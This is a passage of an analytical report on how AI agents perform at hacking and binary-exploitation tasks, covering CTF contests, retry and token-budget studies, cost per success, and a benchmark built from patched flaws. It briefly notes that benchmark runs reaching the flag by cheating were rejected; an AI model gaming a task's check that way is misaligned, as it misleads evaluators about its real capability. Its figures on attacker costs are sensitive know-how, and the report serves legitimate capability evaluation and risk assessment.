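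Anthropic then removed those two bugs and repeated the test. Mythos Preview still achieved at least a controlled crash in 85.2% of attempts, but its rate of full control fell to 4.4%. It could usually influence what the corrupted program did, but could seldom turn that influence into running code. The model had become better at choosing where to start, but the later stages of the exploit chain were still difficult for it.

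Surprisingly, Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs, rising from 4.4% to 12.0%. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had also recognised these bugs as the best candidates but lacked the skill to build primitives from them. Anthropic's explanation was that, once they were removed, the model explored the other bugs more thoroughly and found some it could use.

### From no solves to nearly all of them

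Live contests use new challenges, so a model can't have seen the solutions in training. Claude entered several in 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude did well in the easier ones, solving 32 of 41 challenges in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and 19 of 20 in a contest that matched AI agents against human teams. In April, Claude solved no challenges in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests.

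PlaidCTF was hard for people too, and about 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing. Both contests took place the month before Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic says that Claude made numerous attempts at PlaidCTF but doesn't say how far it got.

The contest that Airbnb held for technology companies in June gives a better idea of how much extra time helped. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and dropped to 39th. Longer runs therefore helped little with the challenges it couldn't solve quickly, much as AISI found with earlier models that levelled off early.

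Claude had some human help in these contests, mainly in setting up its tools. In PicoCTF, it made the slowest progress while a researcher pasted challenges into a chat window, and sped up when it could work directly on a Linux system with security tools. In the contest against human teams, a researcher started several copies, which worked on different challenges at once and submitted flags without supervision. Anthropic gives no token budgets, so the amount of compute used for each solve is unknown.

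Claude also had memory problems during long runs. In a separate network defence contest, one server showed every visitor an animated aquarium, which filled Claude's context window with fish drawn in text characters. The scaffold then summarised the context for a new copy of Claude, which forgot that it had been trying to log in.

At the 2026 DiceCTF qualifiers, less than a year after PlaidCTF, models solved all but one of the pwn challenges, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, by Macaulay and three colleagues at the University of Warwick, who help run a student security society. This is an observation by one of the four, an experienced pwn player, not the result of a controlled test. The account doesn't specify which models solved the challenges, how much people helped them, or how much compute they used.

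This makes the jump from zero hard to interpret. Claude's result at PlaidCTF came from one entrant, while at DiceCTF many teams could run different models many times, and any of those runs could solve a challenge. That is closer to pass@k with a very large k than to a single attempt. A team member may also have steered the model past a difficult step, and the contests set different challenges. Still, repetition alone would not easily explain such a change, because Claude had made numerous attempts at PlaidCTF without solving a challenge.

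According to the Warwick paper, at least one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at a major European contest in October 2025. At GPT-5.5's later cost per solve on Cybench, that would pay for nearly 7,000 solves, so either the contest was much harder or the team used compute very freely. Players also noticed a sharp improvement in AI performance around January and February 2026. Macaulay and colleagues link it more closely to longer context windows, of up to about a million tokens, than to any particular new model. But they infer this from when players noticed the change, and other improvements in models and scaffolds arrived over the same months.

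## Repeated attempts by weaker models

In studies of models released between November 2024 and September 2025, retries helped a lot on beginners' hacking tasks, but even ten attempts per challenge solved few pwn (binary exploitation) challenges. These results suggest that a large budget for retries would not make an older or freely downloadable model nearly as good at binary exploitation as a new one.

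### What $36 bought on beginners' tasks

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve a modest agent with a small amount of compute. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a downloadable coding model from November 2024 that does not reason at length before answering. The compute budget was eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a total cost of less than $36. Each attempt normally ended after 20 rounds, each made up of one model response and the output of its commands.

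Their main test used 36 tasks from InterCode-CTF, the introductory set that Peters also used. The agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to spend the compute: making more attempts, making longer attempts, having the model write itself advice after each failure, training it on its own successful attempts, and having it redesign its scaffold's workflow. The table gives the average number of tasks solved, calculated from their counts of failures.

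| What the compute paid for | Solved before, of 36 | Solved after, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent attempts instead of one | 20.9 | 29.0 |
| Ten attempts, with advice from earlier failures | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| 30 rounds per attempt instead of 20 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| A redesigned workflow, one attempt | 19.8 | 22.8 |
| Training on its own successes, one attempt | 19.8 | 19.2 |

The starting figures differ slightly, presumably because they come from different samples of runs. The rows also differ in the number of attempts. Eight hours of compute covered up to 33 ordinary attempts per task or 15 with advice, but training or redesigning the workflow left only enough for three. Wei and colleagues report that training improved the agent's results on these tasks, but their failure counts show that the results got slightly worse.

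Most of the benefit of retrying came early. The second attempt added 3.6 solved tasks on average, and the tenth added 0.3. After ten attempts, seven of the 36 tasks were still unsolved, so the model probably had almost no chance of solving some of them, even though they were meant for beginners.

Retrying also requires a target that the attacker can reset. A solver can restart the local copy of a pwn program as often as needed, but it can't keep trying to log in to a website that locks an account after several failed attempts.

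### More rounds, different failures

Longer attempts helped this model much less, especially on harder tasks. Wei and colleagues also tested it on Cybench and on NYU CTF, a set of tasks from a university contest. With limits of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, it solved an average of 2.0, 2.6 and 2.5 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and 5.1, 6.5 and 6.8 of the 200 NYU tasks.

The extra rounds mainly changed how the model failed. On the NYU tasks, the number of attempts that ran out of rounds fell from 131 to 73 as the limit rose from 10 to 30. But attempts that ended in output the scaffold couldn't read rose from 14 to 61, and those that overflowed the context window rose from 13 to 32. A long attempt is useful only if the model can stay organised throughout, as o1 did when it kept solving new Cybench tasks late in attempts of up to 100 messages.

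All three benchmarks contain pwn tasks, but Wei and colleagues don't report a separate pwn score. They include the transcript of one pwn attempt, which had a limit of 60 rounds. The model had already made the program print part of its memory, which is often a useful step towards an exploit. From the fifth round on, it wrote that it would inspect the printed addresses, then sent the same message repeatedly until the rounds ran out.

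The model kept going but changed nothing between rounds, so there was no trial and error. A fresh attempt might have taken a different path, which probably helps explain why, on the beginners' tasks, ten attempts gained eight solves while ten extra rounds gained only one.

### Ten attempts at each of 12 binaries

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence about pwn. Before releasing Code World Model, a downloadable coding model, Meta tested it and three other open models on 12 private challenges in native code (programs compiled to run directly on the processor). Five were easy, five medium and two hard. Most required the model to get its own code running on a remote machine. The challenges were private, so the models are unlikely to have seen solutions in training. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, of up to 15 minutes each.

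| Model | Released | Native challenges solved, of 12 | Cybench tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 2 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2 | 11 |
| Code World Model | September 2025 | 1 | 10 |

The only native challenges the models solved were easy. Each model failed all 70 of its attempts at the seven medium and hard challenges, which is stronger evidence of a low success rate than ten failures at one challenge would be. A model that averaged even a 5% success rate on those seven would have had about a 97% chance of solving at least one.

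Reasoning made no visible difference. Code World Model reasons before it responds, and Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting. In both this pair and the pair of non-reasoning models, one model solved two challenges and the other solved one. With so few challenges, only a large advantage from reasoning would have been detectable.

Meta names three main causes of failure. The models had trouble managing multi-step exploits, could not develop techniques beyond widely documented ones, and used debugging tools too little, which led to excessive guessing. The report doesn't give the frequency of each cause.

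Repeated attempts may not make up for a lack of planning when a model relies on guessing. In the overflow example, a model that doesn't use a debugger has to try one length after another, and it learns little from each crash. Ten attempts allow ten guesses, but an exploit with several stages may need several correct guesses in a row. Retrying also doesn't give the model a technique it doesn't know.

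The set-up may have made the models look somewhat weaker than they were. They had only a command line and Python, and Meta acknowledges that they might have done better with richer tools, such as reverse-engineering suites. Sometimes a model described in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of solving it, possibly because of its safety training. The 15-minute limit was short for human solvers, but Meta found that the models' successful attempts usually finished well before it and that more time made almost no difference.

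The report is dated May 2026, and its conclusion that "current frontier LLMs struggle significantly" with binary exploitation was already out of date by then. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 76.5% of Cybench tasks with ten attempts, while the best of these four models solved 27.5%. By mid-2026, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, frontier models could reliably solve most standard pwn challenges.

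### Temperature and response length

Retries help only if the attempts differ. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero its attempts tend to be much alike. Meta normally ran Llama 4 Maverick at zero but raised the temperature to 1 for the hacking tests so that its attempts would vary. Wei and colleagues found that after longer training on its own successes, their model did better in single attempts at the tasks it had trained on, but worse when it had many attempts, because its solutions had become more alike.

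Shao, Rani and colleagues varied the temperature and maximum response length in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2026). They ran Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) on 50 tasks from the NYU set, with one attempt per task at each setting. A longer 2025 version with the same title breaks the results down by category, and the table shows its results for the 11 pwn tasks.

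| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4, solved of 11 | GPT-4.1, solved of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Temperature 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 7 | 4 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Up to 2,048 tokens per response | 4 | 2 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens per response | 6 | 4 |
| Up to 8,192 tokens per response | 7 | 4 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that high temperatures help strong models explore. Sonnet 4's pwn results fit that, but GPT-4.1's don't, and a difference of three tasks between single runs could easily be luck. The experiment also doesn't test how temperature affects retries, which would require several attempts at each setting.

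The finding on response length is even less reliable. Shao and colleagues report that both models did best with a limit of 4,096 tokens and worse with 8,192, and they suggest that long responses overwhelm the model. In the main text of *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Sonnet 4 solved 38 of 50 tasks at 4,096 tokens, but the category results add up to 28 at that limit and 38 at 8,192. One of the two is probably mislabelled. In the category results, neither model did worse on pwn with the longer limit.

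Shao and colleagues also used their default settings to compare seven models from the spring and early summer of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash (June) solved eight of the 11 pwn tasks, Sonnet 4 solved seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) five and GPT-4.1 four. DeepSeek V3 (March) and Qwen3-235B (April) solved two each, and Llama 4 Maverick solved none. One of the 11, *slithery*, requires escaping a restricted Python environment, so solving it is little evidence of skill at exploiting memory corruption.

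Another model graded the attempts by comparing them with an expert's solution. It rated Gemini 2.5 Flash as less systematic than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Flash solved more tasks. This could mean that a less systematic search sometimes works better than a careful plan. But the grader may have marked down good solutions that didn't resemble the expert's, and each model had only one attempt per task. Across all categories, the grader attributed failures most often to gaps in knowledge, followed by failure to develop the exploit.

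### Carrying lessons from one run to the next

After each failure, Wei and colleagues had the model read the record of the attempt and write advice for the next one on what to stop doing and what to try. They rate this as the most effective use of the budget, but their failure counts show only a small benefit. From the second attempt to the tenth, the results with and without advice never differed by more than one task. Five attempts with advice achieved about as much as seven without, but the budget covered fewer than half as many attempts with advice as without.

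Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Team Up*, report a larger improvement on pwn. They tested a system of several cooperating agents that kept a shared memory between runs. The system attempted each of five pwn tasks from a 2021 contest five times, with an hour per run. Its completion rate rose from about 20% in the first run to 60% in the third, then levelled off. The five runs averaged 48%, which matches the results they give for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

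The 60% is the share of tasks that the system completed in the third run alone. These percentages therefore differ from pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds and so can't fall as k grows. Pass@k also assumes independent attempts, whereas the third run here could draw on lessons from the first two. GPT-5 solved each of the five tasks in at least one run, so counting tasks solved in any run would give 100%.

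If the runs had been independent, only luck would have changed the success rate between runs, so a real increase would be evidence that the memory helped. But with only five tasks, the rise from 20% to 60% means the system solved three tasks instead of one. A system with a constant 48% chance on every task would solve at most one in its first run about 21% of the time, so luck could explain much of the change.

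Individual tasks give mixed evidence of learning. The system failed a task called *Truth* twice and then solved it in all three remaining runs, which is consistent with having learned something useful. But it solved *liproll* in the fourth run and failed it again in the fifth. Qi and colleagues conclude that the sequence of actions it had found was brittle.

Other models did worse in the same system. Across the five pwn tasks, Grok-4 (July 2025) succeeded in an average of 36% of runs, Gemini 2.5 (mid-2025) in 32% and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) in 16%. The paper's tables give conflicting figures in places, including for two of DeepSeek-R1's five pwn tasks. The lower figures would put its average at 4%.

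A GPT-5 agent succeeded in only 8% of runs, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agent worked alone and a person had to run each of its commands and pass back the output. Its pwn runs took about 52 minutes on average, close to the one-hour limit, so it may have run out of time for experiments that the automated system could do quickly.

### Retries compared with a better model

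Task difficulty affected these scores more than the number of attempts did. Sonnet 4 solved seven of the 11 pwn tasks that Shao and colleagues used, with one attempt each, but only three of Anthropic's nine with 30 attempts each. Llama 4 Maverick solved none of Shao and colleagues' 11 tasks with one attempt each and one of Meta's 12 with ten. Retries mostly made occasional success more dependable, and seldom got a model past a stage of the exploit that it lacked the skills to complete.

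In late 2026, weaker open models still trailed at binary exploitation, though the tasks were by then much harder. In the main test by Wijayadi and colleagues, the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded at exploitation in none of 100 tasks, while GPT-5.6 succeeded in 20.

None of these studies used very large numbers of attempts on pwn tasks. A model with a 1% chance per attempt at a hard binary would usually fail all of ten attempts but would have a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred. The budget in the study by Wei and colleagues was about a dollar per task, so an attacker could afford far more attempts than these studies used.

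## UK AI Security Institute tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt

Longer attempts barely helped the 2024 coding model that Wei and colleagues tested. But in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that the newest frontier models were still finding solutions after tens of millions of tokens. Each organisation had rerun part of its private collection of hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual.

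AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction. They compared models released before November 2025 with those released that month. Both sets of models did better with more compute, but the newer models gained more. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

It is hard to tell how far the results apply to binary exploitation because the tasks are private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 tasks and splits a 70-task subset by difficulty: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. The skills tested include vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography,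 but AISI has not published the number of binary exploitation tasks or a separate score for them. The 47-task version from 2024 had at least one, the beginners' task *my first pwnie*. The results below are therefore averages over several kinds of hacking, and binary exploitation tasks may benefit more or less than average from a larger token budget.

### Success as a curve

AISI reports its results as cumulative success curves, which show the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. One succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 4 million and one after 30 million, and two fail. The curve stands at 20% from 1 million tokens, 40% from 4 million and 60% from 30 million. McFadyen and colleagues write this as

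S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, and sᵢ is 1 if attempt i eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise. κᵢ is the number of tokens attempt i had used when it first succeeded, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if κᵢ is within the token budget t and 0 otherwise.

Evaluators can plot success rate against token budget from one set of long attempts, without rerunning the tasks at every budget. The curve can never fall, because a success at 4 million tokens also counts at every larger budget. It shows how steeply success rises with the budget and whether it has levelled off by the largest budget tested. If the curve is still rising at that point, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

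In the March experiment, some of the harder tasks were solved only late in long attempts. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but had been solved at least once by 50 million. AISI doesn't give the number of tasks in that experiment, but 8% of a set of around 70 would be five or six.

AISI also found that models' success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.64 doublings (log₂ 25), so the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

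On that line, the model would reach 17.5% at 10 million tokens. The first 8 million extra tokens and the next 40 million would each add 12.5 percentage points. Reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens. The line must eventually flatten, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

AISI's later work suggests a reason for this steady growth. In July 2026, AISI compared how long human experts need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR. Longer tasks needed more tokens, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI summarises this as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Those round numbers rise faster than the power law predicts, since even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as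 many tokens as a one-minute task. But the general pattern means that a small budget rules out the longest tasks first, and each larger budget makes another group of tasks solvable.

If so, the shape of the curve depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. Tasks that need anything from 100,000 to 50 million tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, will produce roughly logarithmic growth. If every task needed about 5 million tokens, the curve would stay low, climb sharply around that point and then flatten.

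The shape of the curve also doesn't show whether the models were planning well or just persisting, because luck alone could produce similar gains with each doubling of tokens. A model that relied entirely on luck might, on any given task, be equally likely to find a solution in every million tokens it spends. If finding one takes 1 million tokens on average for a third of the tasks, 10 million for another third and 100 million for the rest, the average success rate rises by about 8 to 11 percentage points with each doubling between 1 million and 64 million tokens.

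AISI says it can't tell precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used extra tokens. It also says it ran enough attempts to show that success rises with the token budget, but too few to measure the success rates precisely.

### What each success costs

Even with up to 50 million tokens allowed per attempt, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts averaged under $1 on its easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, but some of the hardest approached $100. Testing a model thoroughly is expensive mainly because it takes many attempts. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

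Attackers who can keep trying have more reason to care about total cost than about the success rate of one attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes measuring expected cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The paper gives two examples from tests of a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
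|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many attackers could afford $224, so a 1.7% success rate does not rule out a successful attack. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved, unless a failed attempt would alert the defender or close off the route.

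Estimates based on rare successes are also uncertain. One success in 24 attempts would give Irregular's figure of 4.16%. If that is its source, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost from about $190 to $38,000.

Successful attempts are cheaper because they end once they reach the goal, while many failed attempts continue until they reach the token limit. In the network challenge, a successful attempt cost about $7.15, less than a fifth as much as the average attempt. If every success had cost exactly that much, stopping every attempt at $7.15 would have cut the expected cost per success from $965 to about $172.

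This is also why the cost per success first falls and then rises as the token budget per attempt grows. With a very small budget, almost every attempt ends before it can succeed, so the evaluator pays for many failures per success. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, but beyond some point most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular each saw this pattern on selected difficult challenges.

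AISI's illustrative success rates of 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million produce the same pattern. The table assumes that the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget between those two points, and that attempts stop as soon as they succeed and otherwise use the whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Average tokens used per attempt | Tokens spent per success |
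|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 1.5 million | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 2.0 million | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 2.9 million | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 8.9 million | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 39 million | 129 million |

In this example, a budget of around 3 million tokens per attempt uses the fewest tokens per success, though only 8% of attempts succeed. AISI recommends looking for this minimum when choosing a budget, to measure capability without using too many tokens. But the success rate more than triples at larger budgets, which suggests that the minimum can be a poor guide to what a model can do. An average over many tasks also hides the ones that need more than 10 million tokens, which attempts of 3 million tokens might never solve.

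The price of the model matters at least as much as the budget. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, cost $0.28. Cost per success can't be calculated for challenges that no attempt solves. For these, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluators spent before giving up, because a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a real limit than a failure after $2.

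### Reach, reliability and efficiency

The March experiment compared only a few model generations. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. The models ranged from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model made 355 attempts, five per task.

All ten curves were still rising at the cap, but the test for this was easy to pass. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

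g = [y(50 million) − y(25 million)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in percentage points, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counted as weak if g was below 1. To reach 1, a model had to gain only 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens, which takes two late successes in 355 attempts. By comparison, the line in AISI's illustration rises by about 18 points per tenfold increase. The result therefore shows that every model still solved something late, but it doesn't show that a further doubling would help much.

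There is stronger evidence that newer models make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues ranked the models by release date and by success rate at the cap, and the two rankings almost matched, with a correlation of 0.94 out of a possible 1. Release date correlated equally strongly with the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, measured from the point where a model began to succeed. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, though that correlation was weaker, at −0.36.

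A higher curve can mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separate these possibilities into three measures:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five attempts, which they call unlocking a task. Requiring two successes excludes a single lucky one.
- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks a model has unlocked.
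- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task it has unlocked.

For each measure, the researchers fitted a regression on model release date, task difficulty and the interaction between them. They scaled release dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each coefficient below estimates the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

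| Measure | Coefficient for CTF tasks | Unit | Estimated change, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | Probability of unlocking a task | 49 points higher |
| Reliability | +0.218 | Share of attempts that succeed | 22 points higher |
| Efficiency | −0.599 | log₁₀ of output tokens | About a quarter as many tokens |

The last figure follows from 10^−0.599 ≈ 0.25. The reliability gain is larger than it looks, because a task counts as unlocked only if at least two of five attempts succeed, so reliability must be between 40% and 100%.

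Reach and reliability improved most on hard tasks. The regressions measure difficulty by the median success rate of the other models. On a task where that rate is 30 points below average, the estimated gain in reach is about 72 points instead of 49. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

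Newer models unlock harder tasks, which usually take more tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated the efficiency analysis on the 27 tasks that all ten models had unlocked. The coefficient shrank to −0.396, meaning the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. It's less clear whether the savings were larger on easy or hard tasks. The regression equation implies that they were larger on hard ones, but McFadyen and colleagues interpret a coefficient of that sign to mean that they were larger on easy ones. They place little weight on that coefficient.

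Newer models solved the same tasks with fewer output tokens, which trying more often would not by itself explain. This suggests that they chose better actions, or at least wasted less text on bad ones. However, output tokens don't include what a model reads, so a model could write less while still running many commands. It is less clear why newer models also solved harder tasks, since they could have done so either with better plans or by staying productive for longer.

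Extra compute also helped an open-weight model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt. It would have fallen behind at the larger budget if it could not use long attempts. According to AISI's July analysis, however, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

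### How the budget changes time horizons

The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. AISI requires 80% success, while Peters used 50%. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, capped attempts at 2.5 million tokens. With that budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. For the best models at each point, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on any one model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had horizons well above this trend.

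AISI knew that the cap understated what models could do. It kept the cap partly to make results comparable over time and partly because, without it, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Finding the task length at which success drops to 80% requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt with the cap, and the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed it.

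In July, AISI nevertheless published estimates for larger budgets. At the frontier, the horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The exact figure of 14 hours is unreliable. Unless AISI had added longer tasks since May, it exceeds the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

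A larger token budget also had a large effect in a separate study by Lyptus Research, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

Larger budgets also make progress look faster. For models released in the year before AISI's July analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are shorter than the earlier estimate of 4.7 months (about 143 days), which covered older models.

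A larger token budget makes the trend steeper because it multiplies newer models' horizons by more than older models'; if it multiplied them all equally, the speed of progress would not change. For example, at 2.5 million tokens an older model might have a horizon of 15 minutes and a newer one 2 hours, a difference of three doublings. If 50 million tokens raised the older model's horizon to 30 minutes and the newer one's to 14 hours, the difference would be 4.8 doublings, or 60% more over the same period.

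The faster trend is real, because newer models pull further ahead when they have more tokens. But a doubling time can't describe the pace of progress without a stated token budget. Some of the progress also came without larger budgets. With the cap fixed at 2.5 million tokens, Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, while the best models in the July analysis reached about 2 hours. That eightfold increase is similar to the sevenfold increase that frontier models gained from 20 times as many tokens.

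AISI has since focused on longer tests called cyber ranges, in which an agent attacks a simulated network in many steps. One range, *The Last Ones*, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. By December 2026, models had advanced well beyond those in the budget experiments. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Ranges test a broad mix of skills, so the result reveals little about pwn in particular.

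### Plateaus on other benchmarks

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) concluded in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period. The analysis came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concerned whether limits on the compute used to train models would still work if developers could spend more compute on running them.

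This analysis and AISI's disagree less than they appear to, because logarithmic growth already means diminishing returns, with each additional point taking more tokens than the last. They differ on whether the gains eventually stop.

Ruiloba Portilla's data can't settle that question for hacking tasks, because none of the benchmarks involves an agent that can run an exploit and see the result. The data come from the company Artificial Analysis and cover four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

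Ruiloba Portilla sorted runs of different models into eight bands by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band, so the curves also don't show how any one model's score changes as its budget grows. A model may land in a high band because it is inefficient, so a flat or falling average there doesn't show that extra tokens failed to help any particular model. One comparison in the analysis varies reasoning effort within each of two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Their scores usually rose with more tokens, but Ruiloba Portilla calculated the slopes from just two effort settings, which is too few to reveal a plateau.

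The amounts of compute were also much smaller. In one example, a model needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond. That total appears to cover all 198 questions in the benchmark, which would be about 8,000 tokens per question. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for a single task.

Humanity's Last Exam appears in both bodies of work, and how the tokens are spent seems to matter on it. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers. When they raised the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens per question, the average score rose by 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and by 8.3 points without it. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the plateau analysis leaves out repeated sampling and that its benchmarks are narrow.

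Plateaus also occur in tasks where agents can run code and test their work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Most of the failed attempts there had not run out of tokens. When the models received feedback, 31% of all attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% ended because it ran out of tokens. They give no such breakdown for the CTF tasks, so it isn't clear how many of those failures came from running out of tokens and how many from repeating a failed approach.

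## CyberBinGym: reasoning effort and repeated attempts on the same tasks

AISI's experiments show success rising with the token budget, but they mix several kinds of hacking and don't isolate the effect of reasoning. CyberBinGym, the November 2026 benchmark from Wijayadi and colleagues, tests only binary exploitation. The team ran GPT-5.6 on the same 20 tasks with reasoning off and with reasoning at maximum. They also measured how much repeated attempts increased success. Both experiments are small, but they show the effect of reasoning on binary exploitation more directly than comparisons between different models do.

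### From a security update to a working attack

Each of the 100 tasks starts from a real memory flaw that developers have since fixed. The flaws come from 53 widely used projects, including the encryption tool GnuPG and the PDF library Poppler. The agent receives two compiled copies of the program, one from before the fix and one from after it. An attacker is in the same position when comparing a security update with the old version to attack people who haven't installed the update yet. The agent gets no source code or description of the flaw, and it can't search the web.

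Comparing the copies narrows the search but doesn't identify the flaw. The median program has 2,794 functions, and the median update changed about 1,000 lines of source code across about 30 files. Some of those changes may be unrelated to security.

Wijayadi and colleagues score the crash and the exploit separately. For the crash, the agent must submit an input that crashes the old version but not the updated one. For the exploit, it must take control of a server running the old version and retrieve a random flag. The agent may exploit a different flaw from the one the update fixed. The researchers then check the record of each successful run and reject any that reached the flag by cheating.

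The crash score slightly overstates success. It depends only on how the two copies behave, so an input that triggers a different bug fixed in the same update also counts.

### Results for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3

Each model ran in its own developer's coding agent, so the table compares combinations of model and scaffold.

| Model | Flaws triggered, of 100 | Exploits, of 100 | Average cost per task | Average time per task | Average tool calls per task |
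|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28.11 | 2.1 hours | 283 |
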